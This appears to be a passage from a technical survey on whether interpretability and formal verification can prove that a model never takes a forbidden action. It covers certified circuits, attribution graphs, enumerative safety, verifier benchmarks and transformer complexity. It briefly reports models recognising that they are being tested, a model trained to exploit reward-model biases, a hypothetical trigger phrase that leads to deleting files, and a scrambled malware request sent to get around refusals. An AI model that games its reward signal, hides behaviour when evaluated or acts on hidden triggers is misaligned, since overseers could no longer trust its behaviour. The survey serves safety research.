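Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sampled comparison with a proof. They looked for circuits that stay close to the network throughout a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of small neighbourhoods around chosen images:

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad |f_C(z) - f(z)| \leq \delta$$

Here $f(z)$ is the network's score for the correct answer and $\delta$ is a tolerance. A verifier normally checks one network, but this condition compares two, so Hadad and colleagues placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, fed both the same input, and treated the pair as one larger network. They then used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, to try to prove that no input in the neighbourhoods makes the two scores differ by more than $\delta$. To find the circuit, they started with the whole network and removed a part only if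 the verifier could prove the condition for what remained.

The experiments used four small networks. One classifies photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), one handwritten digits (MNIST) and one German traffic signs (GTSRB), while the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to explain the network's behaviour on three images. The ordinary method checked only those three, while the certified method also covered every image that differed from one of them by a barely visible amount in each pixel.

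| Data set | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the neighbourhoods | Average time per circuit, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 991 s |
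| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

The certified circuits held in every case, as the method requires. On TaxiNet, nine in ten of the sampled circuits failed on some input very close to the images used to find them. The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding one on CIFAR-10 took about fifty minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled circuit.

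A certified circuit is still a local explanation, because its guarantee covers only inputs within the neighbourhoods. Widening the neighbourhoods makes the circuits larger. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes five times as large as in their main MNIST experiment, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified ones kept an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling the permitted change left certified circuits with an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit certified for every possible image might therefore have to contain almost the whole network, in which case it would explain little. Global sufficient reasons have a similar problem, since they often have to include nearly every input feature.

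What a certificate guarantees also depends on the tolerance. In the three classification tasks, the main condition limits only how far the correct class's score can drift, so the circuit and the network could still choose different classes. Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition on MNIST that keeps the correct class ahead of its closest rival. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and met this condition in 73% of cases, while the certified ones averaged 12.0 neurons. An auditor therefore has to know which kind of agreement a certificate covers before using it to support a claim about what the network outputs.

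Another weakness is the choice of value that replaces the removed parts. Setting them to zero may put the network into a state that no real input produces. Hadad and colleagues therefore also required a circuit to give nearly the same score whatever values the removed parts could take on inputs in a neighbourhood. This condition held for 58% of the MNIST circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with average values. Certified circuits always met it, but on CIFAR-10 they kept about 66 of the 72 filters and took an hour and a half each.

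Requiring both kinds of agreement guarantees that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, provided that the removed parts may take at least all the values the inputs in question can produce, and any mixture of those values. Removing parts one at a time then leads to a circuit from which no group of parts can be dropped. The smallest circuit is also the smallest set that shares a part with every "blocking set" (a set of parts whose removal spoils the agreement). This is the counterpart, inside the network, of Ignatiev and colleagues' relation between sufficient and contrastive reasons.

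Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limit of their method. Their biggest network had 72 parts to consider, and each proof covered the inputs near three images.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Even covering every input would not always single out one mechanism. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with six parts and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. The network combines the parts' outputs with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One part computes $x_2$, two compute $x_1$, two compute $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and the last always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

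The first part alone matches the full network's output on all four possible inputs. So does a pair of parts, one computing $x_1$ and the other $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. These two circuits share no parts. Of the 64 possible selections of parts, 16 reproduce the network's output exactly. But removing any one of the first five parts from the full network changes its output on some input, so none of these small circuits fully describes how the network works.

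Trained networks have the same ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR and tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that matched the network perfectly. They also wrote down two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for each. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. They counted a match as perfect if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network.

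This ambiguity doesn't weaken claims about outputs. If one circuit provably agrees with a network on every input and never outputs "delete", then the network never outputs it either, even if 84 other circuits fit equally well. But the ambiguity seriously weakens claims about mechanisms, such as the claim that a model has no dangerous goals. An auditor who finds a harmless circuit that accounts for all the observed behaviour cannot infer that the network uses that circuit to compute its answers.

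A model may also use different circuits for questions that look like one task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) examines addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Sun divided the problems into 64 groups according to the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each group, he measured how much each of the model's roughly 79,000 internal connections mattered, then compared the rankings between groups. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the cutoff, the groups fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number belonged to a different family from those with a longer second number, though the order makes no difference to a sum. Accuracy also differed between groups with the same two digit lengths in opposite order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

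All the groups shared some important components, so a circuit found on one group would be of some use for the others. But someone who studied only sums like 12345 + 67 would rank the components incorrectly for sums like 67 + 12345. For tasks less orderly than arithmetic, nobody knows in advance which groups to test.

### Tracing one prompt through a language model

A single neuron in a large language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to use as the basic units of an explanation. Researchers at Anthropic therefore replace them with features that are easier to label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network whose features read a model's activity at one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and those after it. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes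 include the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words, and its arrows show how strongly one node contributes to another.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". An intervention like this is much better evidence than a plausible graph alone, because it tests a prediction about what the model will do.

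Each graph still describes the model on only one prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their substitute on its own in place of part of an 18-layer model, its most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. To close the gap, they build a separate version of the substitute for each prompt. This version copies the model's attention pattern on that prompt and adds a correction, called an error node, wherever the substitute differs from the original. Its output matches the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point. Like a gradient, the graph has no stated range of inputs over which it holds.

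The corrections also show how much remains unexplained. With 30 million features, the substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku still had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Error nodes have no labels or incoming arrows, so a trail that reaches one stops there. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had prompted the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues think this may be because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text. This failure matters for safety because people trying to get around safeguards often write such prompts.

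Because the attention pattern is copied, the graphs also don't explain why the model directs its attention where it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. If a model behaved dangerously because something suppressed a feature that normally makes it refuse, the graph would not show the suppressed feature.

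Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe their examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in one context but not whether it operates in others. Outside researchers can now use the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to make graphs for openly available models. More graphs would reveal more mechanisms, but each would still cover only one prompt.

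### Reading behaviour over all prompts from the weights

Researchers can instead look at the connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. The direct connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$ has a strength $V_{ij}$ that a program can calculate from the substitute's weights. A complete table of these numbers would be a step towards a global explanation, though it would leave out connections that run through attention.

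The obstacle is what Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Millions of features share the same internal space, so nearly all of them have some connection, including pairs that are never active together on ordinary text. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many had no clear relation to games. They then weighted each connection by how often the two features are active together:

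$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} \, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the two features, and the averages are taken over a data set. TWERA stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution". The list became much easier to interpret.

This repair makes the list depend on the data again, which is a problem for a "never" claim. If two features were never active together in the data, the numerator is zero and the connection vanishes from the list, however large $V_{ij}$ is. Suppose one feature detects a secret phrase and strongly activates another that leads to deleting files. If the phrase isn't in the data, the weighted list shows no connection between them. The raw weights include the connection, but among a vast number of others that have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues also note that the weighting handles inhibition badly,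 because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

The method worked best on a small, closed task. Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in a fixed format. When they kept only the features active on at least ten of these prompts, most connections made sense. Some features recorded the approximate size of the sum, and others worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one that maps last digits of 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5. On a domain this small, though, an auditor could check a "never" claim by running every prompt.

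Ameisen and colleagues describe the long-term goal of circuit research as finding interpretable units whose connections are valid globally, and say that their own work falls short because it offers only "a locally valid attribution graph". Work from 2026 has made substitutes more reliable but has not reached that goal. For example, Ladner and Althoff prove limits on a substitute's error, but each limit covers only one layer and inputs near one sentence.

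### Listing every feature

The most ambitious proposal for using a model's internals to show that it will never do something is called enumerative safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) considers the kind of claim that safety requires, such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually deals with averages over a distribution, but he is worried about the worst case on unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can list all inputs, but it might be possible to list all of a model's features. Every internal state would then be some combination of known features, so checking the features would in a sense cover all of the model's behaviour. Olah calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea".

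*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes the resulting test. A model is safe if all its features are safe and suited to the task, and unsafe if any of them is harmful or simply not understood. For this to support a universal safety claim, three things have to be true:

1. The list contains every feature that can affect the model's behaviour.
2. Each feature's label is correct on every input.
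3. Features that are harmless separately are harmless in every combination.

The remaining error in Claude 3.5 Haiku's substitute shows that current lists fall well short of the first premise. There may also be no single correct list. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found only narrower features, each active on some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the substitute grew.

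A deeper objection is that a model's computation may not consist entirely of features of this kind. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the strong version of that assumption is probably untrue. If so, it is unclear whether listing features and checking each one is a good strategy, because a complete list could still omit part of what the model does.

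The second premise is about labels, which researchers usually assign by looking at texts on which a feature is active. Addition offers a rare chance to check them, because Ameisen and colleagues could see each feature's activity on every problem. They found that many of their labels were wrong. For example, they had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" when it responded to a 6 and a 9 in the last digits. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 53. They ask how much worse the errors must be for the many subtly different features related to refusal. In Ladner and Althoff's rewording experiment, a request about culturing a pathogen activated features about workplace culture, and a wrong reading there would have affected safety.

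The four-input controller shows that the third premise is not true in general. Suppose it has one internal feature for each of the conditions that lead to deletion: no approval, no sandbox, urgent flag, keyword. The controller deletes only when all four features are active, so each is harmless by itself, as is any combination of two or three. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since 30 million features form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs and 3 × 10²⁸ groups of four. Most of these groups may never occur, but establishing which ones can occur requires another claim about all inputs.

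A safe model can also fail the test, because a model needs some representation of deception to recognise a fraudulent email or summarise a detective story. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features related to unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking. It warns that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and suggests studying when they become active and which circuits they belong to. It adds that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety".

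A weaker form of the proposal is more promising. An auditor could ask whether a deception feature can ever influence a particular output, such as a command to transfer money, rather than whether the feature exists. This requires a complete account of the routes to that output, not of the entire model. A proof would still have to cover routes through attention and through any computation the features don't explain.

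### Turning an explanation into a bound

Researchers have proved claims about a very small model by using an account of how it works. Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), studied small transformers trained to output the largest of $K$ numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program called a verifier receives the model's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy:

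$$V(\theta, E) \leq \Pr_{(x, y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f_\theta(x) = y\big)$$

The verifier has to be correct whatever explanation it receives, so a poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, but never to a false guarantee. Unlike most methods that use a model's internals, this one does not require anyone to trust the explanation.

Understanding how a model works can make it less work to prove something about its behavior. Suppose a model receives four numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a proof that uses no understanding of the model would require running the model on each one. But suppose the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof can then compare how much the model attends to each number in every pair, which takes only 4,096 comparisons, and check separately that the model copies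 each of the 64 numbers correctly. The proof must also account for everything the explanation leaves out.

That last step is the main difficulty. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding could shorten proofs, and that a tighter bound indicated a more faithful explanation. However, real weights never match a tidy mechanism exactly, and the differences have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 of these differences, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel and typically add up to no more than about 0.3. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the maximum size and the same sign, and add up to 10. In a model with many layers, these allowances accumulate until the bound guarantees almost nothing.

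Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases. This could help with accuracy, but it would give up the worst-case guarantee that a "never" claim needs. Even a proven bound on accuracy only limits how often a model is wrong. To prove that a model never gives a certain output, the proof would have to rule out that output on every input.

The experiments used transformers with a single attention layer and none of the neuron layers that make up much of a language model. Gross and colleagues also could not much shorten the part of the proof that covers how the model turns what it attends to into an output. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as using the same approach. The method can turn an internal explanation into a guarantee, but its reach so far is very limited.

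### The dispute over interpretability as assurance

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field is unlikely to get much further. They compare AI models to weather systems and brains, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than by tracing each molecule or neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph. They argue that compressing the weights into such an explanation discards the edge cases, which are often where the risks arise.

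Critics also point to the field's record. One study found that saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of a model with random values. Another found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared on a different data set. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months identifying components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components worked less well after a slight change in the question format. In March 2025, DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

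The point about edge cases applies fully to "never" claims, just as a simple rule can be right on fifteen of the controller's sixteen inputs and still miss the deletion. But the argument from size only rules out a complete description that is short enough for a person to read, and a guarantee doesn't have to be short or complete. A computer can check a proof that no person could read, and a proof about one output can ignore most of what a model does, as with the controller whose last step cannot output "delete".

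Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach, in which researchers find patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then adjust those patterns. This may well improve models' behaviour, but it doesn't avoid the problem of coverage, because researchers also find and test these patterns on samples of text.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about the field. He considers it overwhelmingly important to find out what models are thinking, and notes that for decades most people assumed this was impossible. According to AI Frontiers, he expects something like an "MRI for AI" by 2030 to 2035. Olah partly answers the argument from complexity by pointing out that features often come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles. A model with millions of features might therefore still be understandable, as a large but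 well-organised database is. Lindsey and colleagues add that working from the bottom up revealed mechanisms they hadn't thought to look for, while simpler top-down tests are useful once someone has a hypothesis.

The two sides agree more about what present methods can guarantee than their rhetoric suggests. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a search that found nothing would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

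Some arithmetic shows how modest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. The search would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time, and it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 7.7\%$$

With a method that found 99% of dangerous mechanisms, it would fall to about 0.1%. The value of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on the method's detection rate, which nobody has measured for unknown mechanisms in large models.

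A positive finding is much more useful than a negative one. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2 recognised tests came from their internal activity, and nobody could have learned as much from the outputs alone. Transcripts without such signs are harder to interpret, because the models may have had suspicions that the method missed. Anthropic rates the overall risk as low, which is not a claim that its models are incapable of harmful behaviour.

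Its heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals" is a stronger claim, and a search of a model's internals could support it only to the extent that the search would have found such goals if they existed. Researchers can estimate this by planting a goal in a model and checking whether auditors find it. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant to the topic. A planted goal can therefore leave visible traces, but Lindsey and colleagues knew which goal to look for, and a goal that arose by accident in training might be less conspicuous.

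## Proving or enforcing "never" without explaining the model

A "never" claim concerns only what a model does, so an auditor can try to prove it without knowing how the model makes its decisions. If the auditor can't prove it, an engineer can put a check between the model and the files it might delete, so that a forbidden output has no effect. This also works without an explanation of the model's decisions.

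### Searching for a counterexample

Direct verification starts from the network's weights, an input domain $\mathcal{X}$ and a formula $\psi$ that is true of every permitted output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim as

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \psi(f(x))$$

A verifier searches for the opposite, an input that breaks the rule:

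$$\exists x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \neg\psi(f(x))$$

If the verifier finds such an input, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on it. If it proves that no such input exists, the claim holds for the whole domain. It may also run out of time before it can do either.

Suppose a network deletes files exactly when its deletion score is above zero. A verifier calculates an upper bound on that score that holds for every input in the domain. If the bound is zero or less, this proves that the network never deletes files on any of those inputs.

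The hard part is getting a tight bound. For example, a network might have two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. One neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$, another computes $x_1 - x_2$, and the score is their sum. Each neuron's value lies between −2 and 2, so adding the two ranges puts the score between −4 and 4. But $x_2$ cancels out, so the score is $2x_1$ and never exceeds 2. To catch such cancellations, modern verifiers carry formulas in the original inputs through the network as well as ranges.

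ReLU neurons complicate these formulas because their output bends at zero. If a neuron's input $x$ can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the verifier can use the straight line $\tfrac{3}{4}(x+1)$ as an upper bound on the output. At $x = 0$ the line gives 0.75 where the neuron gives 0, and these errors build up from layer to layer. When the final bound is too loose, the verifier handles the neuron's on and off states separately, as Reluplex did on the ACAS Xu networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN calculates bounds for thousands of these cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

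Memory is a practical limit on verification. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB just for its weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. This helped less once the verifier began splitting cases, because the main use of memory was then the adjustable slopes that it stores for each neuron's bounding lines.

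### One input, every input and pairs of inputs

Most verification research studies local robustness, which concerns the inputs near one input $v$. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, define it as

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \quad \|x - v\| \leq \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

No input within distance $\epsilon$ of $v$ may get a different output. The obvious global version makes the same demand of every $v$:

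$$\forall v, x \in \mathbb{F}: \quad \|x - v\| \leq \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

Izza and Marques-Silva consider both definitions problematic, and one of their example classifiers shows the problem with the global one. It has a single numerical feature and outputs 1 when that feature is at least about 0.695, and 0 otherwise. However small $\epsilon$ is, two inputs less than $\epsilon$ apart can fall on either side of the threshold and get different outputs. Any classifier whose features can take all real values has this problem unless it always gives the same output, because if you move from one input to another with a different output in steps shorter than $\epsilon$, the output has to change at some step. "Never deletes" is also a claim about every input, but useful models can satisfy it because it forbids only one output and allows boundaries between the others.

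Global robustness also differs from "never deletes" in comparing two runs of the network. The claim that an admissions network never uses an applicant's hometown does the same. A verifier that examines one output at a time cannot check either, because no single output shows whether another would match it. The usual remedy is self-composition, which *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes as running two copies of the network side by side as one:

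$$(x, x') \mapsto (f(x), f(x'))$$

The verifier can then search this doubled network for a counterexample, meaning two applicants who differ only in hometown but get different decisions. Hadad and colleagues similarly joined a circuit to its network to prove that the two agreed.

Doubling the network makes verification harder but still possible. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), the verifiers of 2017 could not handle global robustness, but later ones verified both global robustness and global fairness. This may be possible because trained networks don't use all the available combinations of neuron states. The verifiers' shared language for stating claims developed more slowly. Its first version could not express a claim about two runs of one network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) lays the formal foundations for a version that can.

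### What verifiers can prove today

Verifiers compete every year on the same networks, claims and hardware budget. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track. It proved 1,982 of them and found counterexamples to 1,182. A few of the test sets show what lies behind the total:

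| Network | Parameters | Inputs that each claim covers | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Stated ranges of five inputs | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples for 186 claims |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The whole state space, with two to six dimensions | 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples for 12 claims |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | A whole square, with two inputs | 20 proofs and 12 counterexamples for 32 claims |
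| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Images close to one image | 18 proofs for 18 claims |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Images close to one image | 123 proofs for 200 claims |

In 2017, checking some of the ACAS Xu claims took days or never finished, but three tools can now settle all 186 within 116 seconds per claim. In the table, whole-domain proofs succeed for the networks in the second and third rows, which have at most six inputs. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, and its claims concern changes to the pixels of particular images, so 18 proofs leave almost every possible image uncovered.

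Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose some accuracy. The most successful of six such image classifiers in the competition got 84% of test images right, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the answer was correct and stable under small changes. Across the six networks, about 5% of 60,000 checks remained unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. A developer could also make a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. One test set does this with a program called ReluSplitter, and α,β-CROWN still settled every claim in it.

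Outsiders can check a counterexample much more easily than a verdict of "proved". On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, 77 more than the winner. The test's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose a verifier that wrongly reports success. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other networks. Rounding also causes trouble because verifiers often treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues test each counterexample in one fixed software environment and acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in another.

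Mathematical proofs have become far larger and easier to trust. In 2026, AI systems wrote very long proofs that a computer can check step by step. Proofs about neural networks have not matched this. The competition does not require a verifier to produce a proof that others could check, though Ladner and colleagues list that as a longer-term goal. A computer could check a very long proof about a network just as well, but the weights of a large model lack a structure that would let a proof cover vast numbers of inputs together, as mathematical ideas do for numbers.

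AI has made verifiers easier to build. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came a close second in competition, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track.

### Language models and other transformers

The number of possible inputs to a language model grows exponentially with the length allowed. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only run the model must, in the worst case, try a number of inputs proportional to the total number possible, because any input it skips might be the one exception.

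A verifier that reads the weights can do better, but attention is hard to bound because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. Suppose $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1. The formula $q - k + 1$ is always at least as large as their product. It is exact at $q = -1$, $k = 1$, but at $q = 1$, $k = -1$ it gives 3 when the product is −1. The formula $k - q + 1$ is also an upper bound, but it is exact at the second point and gives 3 at the first. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combined the two formulas and got tighter bounds on most of their 1,400 test claims. Their ten models were small classifiers that label a sentence as positive or negative, and each claim covered only inputs near one sentence. They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

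Theoretical results show how hard the whole-domain question can become. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied encoders, which read a text and give a single answer. They asked whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. If "accept" stands for a forbidden action, a "no" proves that the encoder never takes it. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, asked the same question about a different simplified transformer, in which each position attends to exactly one other position. The answers depend on how precisely the model stores numbers and how long a text may be:

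| Study | Precision | Text length | Does the transformer accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues | Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Any, if a computer can run the model | At most $n$ tokens | NP-complete if the size of the problem counts $n$ itself, NEXPTIME-complete if it counts only the digits of $n$ |
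| Sälzer and colleagues | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder may represent positions in any way |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

"Undecidable" means no program can answer the question correctly for every such model. NEXPTIME is like NP except that the proofs may be exponentially long, and EXPSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions, no method for their problem takes less than doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 10, $2^{2^{10}}$ is about $10^{308}$.

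The last two rows concern different models, so they don't conflict. The transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues study can restrict attention to earlier or later positions and pick the nearest match, which lets a small model check a very long text for consistency. In a simple example, the transformer accepts a text only if it counts in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a symbol after each number, and neighbouring symbols obey certain rules. More elaborate transformers can check counts up to $2^{2^N}$, though their size grows only as a fixed power of $N$. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can therefore be doubly exponentially long, and an auditor could try every shorter text without finding one that it accepts.

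Real models have fixed precision and a limited context window, so the third row applies to them, and whether one ever produces a given output in a single reading is decidable in principle. If a length limit of n counts as n toward the problem's size, deciding "never accepts" is coNP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. But a limit on each prompt doesn't limit an agent's whole run if the agent can write notes to a file and read them later.

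These results describe the worst case, but they rule out a general method that is fast, always right and always gives an answer, unless standard assumptions about computational complexity are wrong. No tool in the competition came close to proving a property of a language model over its whole input domain.

### Writing down what must never happen

A verifier needs a formula for the forbidden output. "Never calls the delete command" is easy to write as a formula, because a system has a fixed list of commands and a program can check whether an output is on it. But the owner wants the files to survive, and a model that never calls "delete" could still overwrite every file with blank text, or write a script that deletes them when someone runs it. To write "never destroys data" as a formula, an engineer has to describe what each command does to the files.

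"Never deceives" is much harder to prove or enforce, and it has no agreed formal definition. A definition would have to settle whether a true but misleading answer counts, whether deception requires intention, and what it means for a model to believe something. A list of forbidden sentences wouldn't work, because the same sentence can deceive one reader and inform another. A verifier can't search for counterexamples until someone decides how to recognise one.

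Researchers often verify a substitute claim that they can write down. One test set in the competition was motivated by EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. Its designers collected phrasings of this question and generated rewordings of each. They used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, reduced each list to 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the rewordings of a sentence. The claim is that a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies every point in the box as this question. Together with similar claims about medical queries, there were 1,080 boxes. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all of them, proving the claim for 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

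Even a proof here would not show that the chatbot obeys the legal rule, because the proof covers the classifier that recognises the question, not the chatbot's answers. A new way of asking may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample may also be harmless, since some points inside the box may correspond to no sentence.

### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Instead of writing a formula for safe behaviour, one can compare a new model with an old one that people already trust. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation between a model $f$ and a reference model $f_0$ as

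$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(f(x), f_0(x))$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and the certification set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every input the model might receive, however unlikely. If $D$ is the difference between two predicted probabilities, a bound on the deviation becomes a "never" claim. Suppose a trusted model never gives one group of loan applicants more than a 10% chance of approval, and the new model never differs from it by more than 20 percentage points. Then the new model never gives anyone in that group more than a 30% chance.

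How much computation this takes depends on the structure of the models. Two decision trees each divide the domain into leaves with constant outputs, so a program only has to compare the leaves that overlap. If one tree has 121 leaves and the other has 100, that is at most 12,100 comparisons. In an additive model, each feature contributes separately to the score, so a program can find the highest and lowest contribution of each feature and total the highs and lows separately. With 300 features of 256 values each, it looks up 76,800 numbers instead of running the model on $256^{300}$ inputs. This works only if the certification set allows every combination of values. For forests of trees, Wei and colleagues can calculate bounds, but an exact answer may take too long.

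The model under examination must itself be transparent. Wei and colleagues find that if either model is a black box, the guarantee is no better than with two black boxes, however simple the other model is. But no one has to read the model, because a program can use its structure to prove the claim with little computation, whether or not a person finds that structure clear.

One case study compared a new additive model with a trusted decision tree for mortgage applications. The tree gave a low probability of approval to applicants whose debts were too high for their income. The models disagreed most on applicants in this group who had asked for preapproval, which the additive model counted heavily in their favour. An expert might decide that the tree was right to reject them. In another group, the tree gave everyone the same probability, about 65%, while the additive model distinguished stronger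 applications from weaker ones, so that deviation may have been an improvement. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as a danger in itself.

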